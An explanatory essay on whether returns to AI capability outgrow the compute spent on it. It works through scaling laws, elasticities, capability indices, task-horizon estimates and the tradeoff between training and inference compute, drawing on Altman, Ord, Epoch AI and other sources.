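# Do the returns to AI capability grow faster than the resources spent on it?

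## The claim, and what it would take for it to be true

Developers create an AI model like the one behind ChatGPT through a training run, in which software adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Researchers measure the size of a run by its compute, the amount of computation it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models improve in a regular way with more compute, and the curves that researchers have fitted to this improvement are called scaling laws. Developers have invested heavily on the basis of those curves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computing resources for training one of the most capable models cost roughly $500 million, with projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Developers and economists disagree about whether the returns grow as fast as the spending.

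In *Three Observations*, a short post of February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman argued that the returns to AI capability grow faster than the resources spent on it. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly training compute, data, and inference compute (the computation used each time someone uses the finished model). He added that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. He also claimed that the "socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is super-exponential in nature", so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

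A logarithm rises by equal steps when its input rises by equal multiples, so going from 10 units of compute to 100 brings the same gain as going from 1 to 10. That alone is a weak reason to keep investing, so Altman's case for doing so rests on his claim about value. He cites the scaling laws as support for the logarithm. He supports the fall in prices with the price per token (the word fragment used for billing), which dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. He offers no data to show that value is super-exponential, and no unit for either intelligence or value.

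The philosopher Toby Ord had drawn a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same kind of evidence a month earlier, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). The essay starts from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition rises in a straight line as compute grows, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute again. A companion essay, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), explains that such charts mislead because people are used to a logarithmic vertical axis, where a straight line understates exponential progress. When the horizontal axis is logarithmic instead, a straight line makes slow progress look faster than it is.

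Ord's other figures support the same conclusion. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times the compute of the one before. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper, test loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so halving the loss takes twenty doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. Ord told the podcast 80,000 Hours that developers had already achieved one such halving, and the next would take another factor of a million. In his account, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year but don't change the shape of the curve, so the next gain still takes as much compute relative to the last.

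Altman and Ord both describe measured quality as growing roughly with the logarithm of compute. They differ on how much a further step of quality is worth, though Ord thinks it "entirely possible" that financial returns rise very quickly with technical quality. He notes that if financial returns grew faster than the resources spent, that would explain an industry with a few players, each investing as much as it can.

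### What the words mean

Economists measure this with an elasticity, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. On a chart of output against input with logarithmic axes, the elasticity is the slope of the line. If output is proportional to the input raised to some power, the elasticity is that power. Returns to compute are superlinear when the elasticity is above one, meaning that doubling compute more than doubles the return.

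The effect of compute on value is the product of two elasticities, that of quality with respect to compute and that of value with respect to quality. The first can be small if the second is large. Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, and by his figure, doubling compute raises accuracy by about 3.5 per cent. For value to keep pace with compute, that 3.5 per cent gain must double what the model is worth, which means value would have to grow as the twentieth power of accuracy.

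Value here means what users and society gain from a model. Revenue is the part that users pay to the developer, and profit is what the developer keeps after costs. The three can grow at quite different rates, so arguments about "returns to scale" in AI can go wrong by treating them as the same.

The most common confusion is between average and marginal returns. The average return is total value divided by total compute, while the marginal return is the value added by the last unit of compute. Elasticity is the marginal return divided by the average return, so at an elasticity of 0.5, the last unit adds half as much value as the average unit. A developer can therefore truthfully report a high return on its total spending even if its most recent spending brought in very little.

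The exponent also depends on which compute is counted. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs; the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Altman's "resources" also include the compute used to serve users. The choice matters when these parts grow at different rates. For example, if value and the compute for final training runs both grow tenfold while total compute grows fivefold, the exponent is 1.0 measured against final training runs and 1.43 measured against the total.

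Better algorithms distort the calculation in a similar way. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Ord uses estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that raw compute grew about fourfold a year and efficiency about threefold, so effective compute grew about twelvefold. If value also grew twelvefold a year, its elasticity would be 1.0 with respect to effective compute and nearly 1.8 with respect to raw compute. Using the higher figure would mean attributing gains from better algorithms to bigger training runs.

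Cunningham and colleagues point out that the answer can reverse depending on whether the output in their model stands for a whole country's GDP or a single AI firm's revenue. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes markets with positional rewards, such as a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best. A firm that doubles its compute in such a market may move from second place to first and multiply its revenue. If every firm doubles its compute, the ranking doesn't change and the same firm wins the same contract, so returns can be superlinear for one firm but poor for the industry.

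Whether that firm's lead would last is disputed. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argued that the returns to raw compute diminish so strongly that even a company scaling exponentially faster than its rivals ends up with little advantage in capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, which the same three researchers wrote with others, concludes that the answer depends on how capability is measured. Laggards always catch up eventually on a measure with a ceiling, such as percentage correct, but the leader keeps a permanent lead on some measures without one. Which kind matters commercially depends on what customers will pay for, so Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a "singularly important metric" of AI capabilities.

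Altman's argument is weakest where it moves from social to private gain. He claims that socioeconomic value grows super-exponentially and concludes that investment will continue, but investors' returns depend on revenue. In *Three Observations*, he writes that AI may turn out like the transistor, whose gains spread so widely that nobody thinks much about transistor companies. He repeated the comparison in July 2025, saying that the transistor's value "diffused throughout all of society" (Fortune, 2025). Gains that spread this way benefit society but may not reward the companies' shareholders. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI firms' revenue is probably a small share of the value they create. If that share stays constant, revenue grows exactly as fast as value, so its small size doesn't affect the elasticity. If competition shrinks the share as models improve, revenue grows more slowly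 than value.

### The test

Suppose that quality Q rises with the natural logarithm of compute C, and that value V rises exponentially with quality:

Q = a ln C

V = e^(kQ)

The constant a is the number of points of quality that an e-fold (roughly 2.7-fold) increase in compute buys. The constant k is the proportional rise in value that comes with one more point. Put the first line into the second, and the exponential undoes the logarithm:

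V = e^(k · a ln C) = C^(ak)

Value is proportional to compute raised to the power ak. Returns are superlinear if ak exceeds 1, linear if it equals 1, and diminishing if it is less than 1. So value can grow exponentially with intelligence even when returns to compute diminish. If k is small enough that ak is 0.1, for example, a tenfold increase in compute raises value by about a quarter.

Only the product ak is meaningful, because a and k each depend on the scale used to measure capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, has an arbitrary scale with no maximum. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If Epoch doubled every distance on the scale, a would double, k would halve, and their product would not change. This makes Ord's twentieth power somewhat less discouraging, since it depends on the choice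 to measure capability by loss. Fogelson and colleagues, using a later scaling law and counting only the part of the loss that more compute can remove, find that halving the error takes roughly 90 times the compute. By that measure, value would need to grow as about the 6.5th power of accuracy to keep pace with compute. That sounds much more achievable, but neither exponent measures how fast value actually grows.

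If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 ECI points, which is about the slope Cunningham and colleagues use in their calibration, then the constant a is 15 divided by ln 10, or about 6.5. For value to keep pace, k must be at least 0.154, which means value has to double about every 4.5 points.

| Value doubles every | Value after 10 times the compute | Exponent ak | Value after 1,000 times the compute |
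|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 times | 0.90 | 512 times |
| 4.5 points | about 10 times | 1.00 | about 1,000 times |
| 4 points | about 13.5 times | 1.13 | about 2,400 times |

Only a small difference in how fast value doubles separates diminishing returns from superlinear ones. GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If value doubles every 5 points, a model of GPT-5's quality is worth 16 times as much as one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's quality, and if it doubles every 4 points, 32 times as much. Telling diminishing returns from superlinear ones would therefore require knowing that ratio to well within a factor of two, with prices and the number of users held fixed.

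If the logarithm of value is a function f(Q), the elasticity of value with respect to compute is a times the slope of f. When value grows exponentially with quality, the slope is constant. When it grows super-exponentially, each further point of quality raises value by a larger percentage than the last, so the slope and the elasticity rise as models get better. The elasticity need not pass 1, however. It could level off at 0.8, for example, or keep rising too slowly to matter. An elasticity that starts at 0.5 and gains 0.05 with every tenfold increase in compute reaches 1 only after compute has grown ten-billion-fold.

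In a stricter sense of "super-exponential", value eventually outgrows every exponential. The exponent then passes 1 at some point, but possibly at a level of compute that nobody can build. Altman does not specify which sense he means. An ordinary exponential with ak above 1 would support his argument better than a super-exponential whose exponent starts too low to pass 1 at an achievable level of compute.

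### Whether an investment pays

Superlinear returns would make the case for scaling very strong, but scaling can be profitable without them. Suppose a developer earns $5 billion from $1 billion of compute, the price of compute is constant, and revenue grows as compute to the power of 0.9. At $10 billion of compute, it earns just under $40 billion. Each dollar brings in about $4 on average instead of $5, but profit rises from $4 billion to nearly $30 billion if compute is the only cost. After six tenfold increases from the original $1 billion, the last dollar spent would still bring in slightly more than a dollar. With an exponent of 0.5 and the same starting point, the last dollar stops paying for itself once spending reaches $6.25 billion. How far the exponent is below 1 therefore matters much more than whether it is below 1. Ord himself makes a similar argument that a system able to replace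 more than half of human labour might be worth a very large and inefficient outlay.

Superlinear returns don't guarantee a profit either. Suppose another developer has an exponent of 1.13 but earns only $100 million from its first $1 billion of spending. When it spends $10 billion, it earns about $1.35 billion, and its loss grows from $900 million to more than $8.6 billion. Its revenue would overtake its spending only after spending had increased tenfold more than seven times, to hundreds of times what the world economy produces in a year. Elasticities describe growth, but they leave out the starting level of revenue, the long delay between paying for chips and being paid by customers, the cost of borrowing, and any rise in chip prices when everyone buys at once.

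The present risk lies in those omissions. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Wachter and Wachter warn that the firms risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow in proportion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such spending as a bet on uncertain returns. If the revenue doesn't come, companies may cut spending sharply. Training compute, which has been growing fivefold a year, would then grow more slowly, and further gains in capability would depend more on better algorithms.

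## How measured quality rises with training compute, and why the choice of scale matters

How much capability a developer would lose if compute grew more slowly depends on the curve that links the two. Researchers know that curve best when capability is measured by loss. A language model predicts text one token at a time, and its loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. There are several more steps between loss and something customers might pay for, and the returns to compute look quite different at each one.

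### Compute and loss

A developer can spend training compute on a bigger model, with more parameters (the adjustable numbers), or on more training text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text to measure the effect of each. Their result usually goes by the name of the model they built with it, Chinchilla. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, sets out how it becomes a law about compute alone. It starts with loss as a function of the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

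L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Training takes about six floating-point operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and a developer with a given C has to trade size against data. At the best split, moving a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss. That condition keeps the two shrinking terms in a fixed proportion, so they fall together as compute grows:

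L = E + K/C^κ, with κ = αβ/(α + β)

The exponent κ is smaller than both α and β because extra compute has to be split between parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate α, the exponent for parameters, at about 0.34 and β, the exponent for data, at 0.28, which gives a κ of about 0.15. Gundlach and colleagues write the fitted law as 1.7 + 1,070/C^0.155.

To halve the part of the loss that compute can remove, C^0.155 has to double, where C is training compute. Compute therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.155), or just under 90. Going from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP cuts the removable loss from 0.20 to 0.10, but the total loss, which includes a floor of 1.70 that compute cannot remove, falls only from 1.90 to 1.80, or about 5 per cent. The size of the improvement from the same hundredfold increase in compute thus depends on whether one subtracts the floor first.

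The figure is also very sensitive to the exponent, κ. Lu illustrates the law with a κ of 0.063, and at that value halving the removable loss would take about 60,000 times the compute.

### Loss and benchmark scores

Suppose that answering a question takes T tokens and every one of them has to be right. If L is now the removable loss per token, the model gets each token right with probability e^(−L). If the tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−LT). Fogelson and colleagues, extending an argument that Schaeffer and colleagues made in 2023, put the scaling law into this expression:

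accuracy = e^(−KT/C^κ)

This forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The table gives values for an invented benchmark with T = 10, calculated using Gundlach and colleagues' constants.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Removable loss per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.42 | 2% |
| 10^24 | 0.20 | 13% |
| 10^26 | 0.10 | 37% |
| 10^28 | 0.05 | 61% |
| 10^30 | 0.024 | 79% |
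| 10^32 | 0.012 | 89% |

The loss falls by the same proportion in every row. Accuracy rises slowly at first, then by 24 points per row in the middle, then more slowly again. In the last rows the share of wrong answers falls from 39 to 21 to 11 per cent, nearly halving each time even as the gains in accuracy shrink. This happens because e^(−LT) is close to 1 − LT when LT is small, which makes the error rate roughly proportional to the loss. Halving the error therefore takes about 90 times the compute, as halving the loss does.

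Engineers often count reliability in nines (99 per cent is two nines, 99.9 per cent is three). If halving the error rate takes 90 times the compute, each extra nine takes about three million times the compute. That multiple is very large, but it is the same for every nine, so on this scale the returns to each tenfold increase in compute don't shrink.

Real answers contain many trivial tokens and a few decisive ones, and errors on them are not independent, so this derivation explains the shape of the curve better than its exact position. Work by Owen (2024), which Fogelson and colleagues cite, supports the shape directly by fitting S-curves in log compute to two broad collections of test questions, BIG-Bench and MMLU. It is harder to know where such a curve levels off. Gundlach and colleagues' own fit to MMLU has a ceiling of 80 per cent, and no model in their data scored higher.

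A benchmark score has to flatten as it nears its maximum, even if the model keeps improving, so flattening is weak evidence that scaling has hit a wall. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, Shukla (2025) fits an S-curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to human-level AI. A tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points at around 10^25 FLOP, about 3 points at around 10^26, and less than 1 point beyond 10^27. But by the essay's own figures, going from 90 to 95 per cent halves the number of wrong answers with 5.6 times the compute, far less than the 90-fold increase Chinchilla implies for halving the removable loss. The essay also makes scaling look better than it is by using 0.34, the exponent for parameters, as the exponent for compute. With that exponent, halving the removable loss would take only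 about eight times the compute.

### A scale without a ceiling

One way around the ceiling is to combine many tests of different difficulty, so that some of them always have room left. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They give every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assume that

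score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that took both an easy and a hard test fix the distance between the two, and the chain of overlaps puts GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale even where nobody gave them the same tests.

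This scale should rise in equal steps as compute multiplies. Near the top of a logistic curve, the error shrinks exponentially as capability rises, so capability behaves like the number of nines, which the scaling law makes linear in log compute. Cunningham and colleagues find roughly this pattern. They regress ECI on log compute to get the slope used in their calibration, about 6.5 points per e-fold, and the relationship looks close to a straight line across many orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues gave their model no information about compute or release dates, so they did not build the straight line in.

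Because the index reduces capability to one number, it hides specialisation. Claude models do better than the fit predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Several do worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models do better than predicted there. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet.

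### Effective compute and how fast it grows

The slope of 6.5 measures the return to extra compute only if the regression has separated the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, because models trained with more compute also tend to use better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by assuming that capability depends only on effective compute, so doubling training compute has the same effect as doubling algorithmic efficiency.

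Fogelson and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year. A factor of about 1.36 comes from chips that do more computation per dollar, and a factor of 3.0 from higher spending. Cunningham and colleagues give a range of 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, but warn that data on models since 2024 are scarce. They also cite an estimate that the world's total stock of AI computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. If training runs keep growing faster than this stock, they will take up an ever larger share of it.

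The contribution of better algorithms is the least certain. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain from better pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) cluster around threefold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate 3.5-fold including later stages of training, and Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho's 2026 estimate of tenfold.

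These rates allow a rough check on the slope. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models gained 0.55 units of capability a year on their original scale. GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI. On the original scale, it is 0.84 units above Sonnet's first release and 0.68 above its second, so 0.55 units is somewhere between 13 and 16 ECI points. The table compares this yearly gain with what a slope of 6.5 predicts if training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year.

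| Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth of effective compute | Predicted ECI points a year | Slope that would give 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 11.5 times | 16 | 6.1 |
| 3.5 times | 14 times | 17 | 5.6 |
| 10 times | 41 times | 24 | 4.0 |

The lower estimates of algorithmic progress fit the slope well, but the tenfold estimate doesn't. If the tenfold estimate is right, the true return to extra compute is probably nearer 4 points per e-fold, and better algorithms account for the rest of the slope. It would then be much harder for value to keep pace with compute, because value would have to double about every 2.8 points instead of every 4.5.

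The assumption that algorithms and compute simply multiply each other's effects is doubtful. In a second 2025 paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and other colleagues found that better pretraining methods raised efficiency by a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only while T is larger than A. If T stops growing, capability cannot rise above T², however good the algorithms become. To the extent that real algorithms resemble this, some of the progress credited to better algorithms also required larger training runs, and the return to compute is higher than a calculation with fixed algorithms suggests.

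In Lu's account, a power law determines how much compute the next improvement needs, while better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and better software reduce the energy and time that compute takes. With a constant yearly budget and no gains in efficiency, cumulative compute grows only linearly, so progress under a power law with a small exponent is very slow. Lu says that scaling "requires" repeated doublings of efficiency in the sense that progress would otherwise be this slow.

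### When does a small budget catch up?

If everyone benefits from better chips and algorithms, a developer who never raises its budget still gets better models every year. Gundlach and colleagues claim that outspending rivals brings little lasting advantage, based on a calculation of how far such a "meek" developer falls behind. They compared a fixed budget of $1,000 with one that starts at the same level and grows about 3.6-fold a year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the gap in loss widens at first because the bigger spender's loss falls faster. The gap then narrows as the bigger spender approaches the minimum possible loss while the smaller one's loss keeps falling.

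Under their formula, the gap peaks at about 0.2 units of loss a little over three years after the start and falls to about 0.01 by year twenty. With the exponent from OpenAI's older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years.

One objection is that nobody knows how much a difference of 0.01 units of loss matters. In one interpretation, from Gundlach and colleagues, a smaller gap between two models' losses means that an ideal observer would need more text to tell which model predicts it better. They also conceded that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards rather than from human text, could teach skills that a fixed body of text doesn't contain, and that tiny differences might still matter in competition.

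Fogelson and colleagues turned the objection into a theorem. Take any measure of performance P that never falls as compute rises, and let the effective compute of two developers grow from the same start C₀ by yearly factors f (fast) and s (slow), both above 1. The gap after t years is

P(f^t C₀) − P(s^t C₀)

They call the measure "meek" if this gap shrinks to zero for every choice of f, s and C₀, and "mighty" otherwise. Every bounded metric is meek, because both developers' scores rise towards the same upper limit, so the gap between them shrinks to zero.

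Among measures without a ceiling, the dividing line between meek and mighty is the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, ln ln C. The logarithm of each developer's compute grows in proportion to t, faster for one than the other, so the gap keeps widening on a log scale. Taking the logarithm again makes the gap settle at a constant, ln(ln f/ln s). An unbounded measure is therefore meek only if it grows more slowly than ln ln C, subject to a condition that rules out erratic curves. Few measures grow that slowly, since ln ln C rises by only 0.7 when compute rises from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP. In practice, almost any unbounded measure that an engineer would use is mighty.

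The same ability can be measured on both a meek scale and a mighty one. In the Bradley–Terry model of games, each player has a strength, and a player with strength x beats one with strength y with probability x/(x + y). Suppose a human champion has strength 1, a cheap chess program 99 and an expensive one 990. The cheap program beats the champion 99 per cent of the time and the expensive one 99.9 per cent, so the extra money adds less than one percentage point to the win rate against the champion. Yet the expensive program beats the cheap one 91 per cent of the time. Win rate against the champion is meek because it has a ceiling. Strength can keep growing, and studies of games such as Hex have found that it grows as a power of training compute, so it is mighty.

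Fogelson and colleagues make the same point with software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would take. The example assumes METR's older trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, and starts a fixed-budget developer and a frontier developer level with GPT-4. With the constants Fogelson and colleagues use, after four years the frontier model succeeds on 89 per cent of one-hour tasks and the fixed-budget model on 56 per cent. After ten years, both succeed on more than 97 per cent, so an engineer who checks an AI's code every hour would hardly care which to use. But the frontier model's horizon is by then about 200 times longer, which matters to an engineer who wants to hand over the longest job possible. They present this as a stylised exercise,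 not a forecast.

This weakens the original "meek models" conclusion a good deal, since the convergence came from measuring loss, but it doesn't establish that scaling pays. On a measure that grows with the logarithm of compute, which is "mighty", the leader pulls further ahead every year, yet the percentage gain from each doubling of compute shrinks towards zero. For returns to keep pace with compute, whatever the developer sells has to grow roughly in proportion to compute, a far stronger requirement than having no ceiling.

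### Long chains of steps

Task length looks like a good candidate for a measure that grows fast enough. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, note that employers often pay people for their time, so the length of task a model can finish may track its economic value better than its accuracy on short questions. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s gives

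H = ln s / ln p

| Reliability per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent would barely raise the score on a short benchmark, but it would make the longest feasible task ten times longer. When errors are rare, the feasible length is roughly proportional to one divided by the error rate, so each halving of the error rate doubles the length.

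Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on a task so simple that planning and knowledge play no part. The model gets a dictionary that assigns whole numbers to a set of five-letter words. At each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models tested, from two families with 4 to 32 billion parameters, got the first turn right almost every time. Bigger models stayed accurate for many more turns, which supports the main claim. But the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. A model with a constant error rate would have to be wrong on more than 4 per cent of turns to fail that soon, which is far above Qwen3-32B's error rate on the first turn.

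The independence assumption therefore fails, at least for these models. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' chat histories to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more mistakes the history contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Very large models stayed almost perfectly accurate when the history was entirely correct, so size solved the problem of long inputs, but it did not stop earlier errors from causing later ones. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect, even when the whole history was wrong.

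In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 432. If the formula held, those lengths would correspond to per-step reliabilities of 99.99 and 99.95 per cent, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points would account for a fivefold difference in length. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well behave differently.

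Errors can also be less damaging than the formula assumes, because an agent that checks its work can fix a mistake. The formula also implies that a model's horizon at 50 per cent success should be about 3.1 times its horizon at 80 per cent, but METR found a ratio of about five. One likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, so success falls more gradually with length than it would in a chain of identical steps.

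Even where the formula holds, relating task length to compute also requires a law for how errors fall as compute grows. If per-step errors fall like Chinchilla's removable loss, task length grows as C^0.155. Doubling compute then makes feasible tasks only 11 per cent longer, and going from 69 steps to 138 takes about 90 times the compute. Sinha and colleagues are right that ever smaller gains in accuracy can produce exponential growth in task length over time. But compute also grew exponentially over the same period, and under a power law with a small exponent, that is enough to produce exponential growth in task length, at a slower rate. Length would grow in proportion to compute only if the error rate fell in inverse proportion to compute.

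### Time horizon and compute

The length of tasks that AI models can complete has grown faster than an exponent of 0.155 predicts. With effective compute growing about 11.5-fold a year, that exponent would double task length every 22 months, but METR observed a doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Errors on METR's tasks must have fallen faster than the loss did, perhaps because developers started training models directly on such tasks, or because models learned to catch their own mistakes.

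Whitfill and colleagues estimated the link more directly, using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The developers of each family used the same methods at several sizes, so differences within a family mostly reflect compute. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope in both families. A single shared slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95 per cent after they corrected for models whose mix of size and data was inefficient. The evidence is fairly thin, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive. It covers only two families, they inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and the line bends down somewhat at the top.

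In the model, horizon growth equals the combined growth of training compute and algorithms, raised to an exponent. A seven-month doubling is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. If compute grows 4- to 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, the exponent is between 0.4 and 0.5. The 3.5-fold estimate comes from the same analysis as the model's slope, so this calculation mostly recovers that slope and doesn't confirm it. At exponents in that range, doubling the task length takes four to six times the compute.

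The ECI gives a higher figure. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale explains 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon, and that the horizon multiplies by about 40 with each unit. In ECI terms, it doubles every 4.5 to 5.5 points. Combined with the slope of 6.5 points per e-fold, that implies an exponent between 0.8 and 1.0. Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from the pace of recent progress. Ho and colleagues' trend implies that horizons double every four to five months, not every seven. Putting those faster rates into Whitfill and colleagues' equation raises the exponent to between 0.6 and 0.8, but if algorithms improved tenfold a year, the exponent drops back to around 0.5. Task length most likely grows less than proportionally with training compute, though the highest estimates allow proportional growth.

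The exponent also depends on which compute is counted. Whitfill and colleagues counted all of OpenAI's research and development compute from 2018 to 2025, including experiments, and found that it grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon. Their model gives an exponent of about 1 because it attributes better algorithms to the experiments that produce them. In that model, halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, they estimate that models would reach month-long tasks at 50 per cent success in 2033 instead of 2029, and that the delay at 80 per cent success would be seven years.

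The exponent of 1 probably overstates the return to compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that only experiments limit algorithmic progress. This also rules out the possibility that AI researchers speed up progress without more chips. Staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year over roughly the same period, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. If those people contributed to progress, some of the growth in task length came from hiring.

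## Training a model once and running many copies

Even if capability grows more slowly than training compute, a developer's output can grow faster than its total compute, because the developer can also run more copies of the model. *Train once, deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) uses this to argue for superlinear returns. Training a frontier model can take tens of thousands of chips, but each running copy needs only a few dozen. No employer could justify spending that much to train one person, because nobody can copy the person afterwards.

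Their essay, which Epoch AI published, treats output as a function f(T, I) of training compute T and total inference compute I. Output could be lines of code of a certain quality, for example. The first assumption is that running twice as many copies of the same model produces twice as much:

f(T, I) = g(T) · I

The second is that inference compute can make up for missing training compute at a constant rate c:

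f(T, I) = f(T/x, I · x^c)

A developer who cuts training compute by a factor of x can therefore keep output the same by multiplying inference compute by x^c. If c is 1, a tenfold cut in one requires a tenfold increase in the other. Since this holds for every x, set x equal to T and then apply the first assumption:

f(T, I) = f(1, I · T^c) = g(1) · I · T^c

Output is proportional to I · T^c, so doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c). That is a factor of 4 if c is 1, and about 2.8 if c is 0.5. The elasticity of output with respect to total compute is 1 + c, so output grows faster than compute for any c above zero.

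In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, a developer starts with 10^26 FLOP each for training and inference. Doubling inference compute alone doubles output, because the developer can run twice as many copies. Doubling training compute alone also doubles output if the better model needs half as much inference compute for the same work. Doubling both then gives four times the output for twice the compute.

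Economists make a similar argument about research. Twice as many people and machines can produce twice as much with existing technology, and if some of those people are researchers, the technology improves too. Erdil and Besiroglu think the argument is stronger for AI, which gains from copying as well as innovation. They also show that growth would accelerate in an economy that reinvested all its output in chips.

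### How training compute replaces inference compute

The simplest way to save inference compute is overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla scaling law recommends. This takes more training compute, but the smaller model uses less compute for each token it generates. The exponents estimated by Hoffmann and colleagues imply that a model half the recommended size needs about 1.2 times the training compute to reach the same loss, a model a quarter of the size about 2.9 times, and a model an eighth of the size about 100 times. A model below roughly a tenth of the recommended size cannot reach that loss with any amount of text. The rate c is therefore very favourable for the first halving of model size and very poor by the third.

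Distillation also shifts compute from inference to training. The developer trains a small model on the outputs of a more capable one. Pruning removes the least important parameters from a trained model and retrains what is left. Other techniques add inference compute instead. A game-playing program can search through more possible moves before choosing one, and a language model can reason at greater length or produce many answers and have a checker pick the best.

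*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) provides the main evidence for c. It estimates how much training and inference compute can be traded against each other using several of these techniques. The table gives the estimates in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the last column divides the inference figure by the training figure.

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute | Implied c |
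|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining a language model | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Search in the board game Hex, weak play | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Search in Hex, strong play | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Many answers, expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Many answers, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 2 |

Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb is that each technique can cut training or inference compute by about one order of magnitude if the other increases by somewhat more than one order of magnitude. This puts c a little above 1 when a developer adds inference compute and a little below 1 when it adds training compute. Erdil and Besiroglu use values around 1, "though with substantial uncertainty". The value of 2 applies only where a computer can easily check answers, as with formal proofs in mathematics or code that must pass automatic tests. Villalobos and Atkinson didn't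 expect many economically important tasks to be like that.

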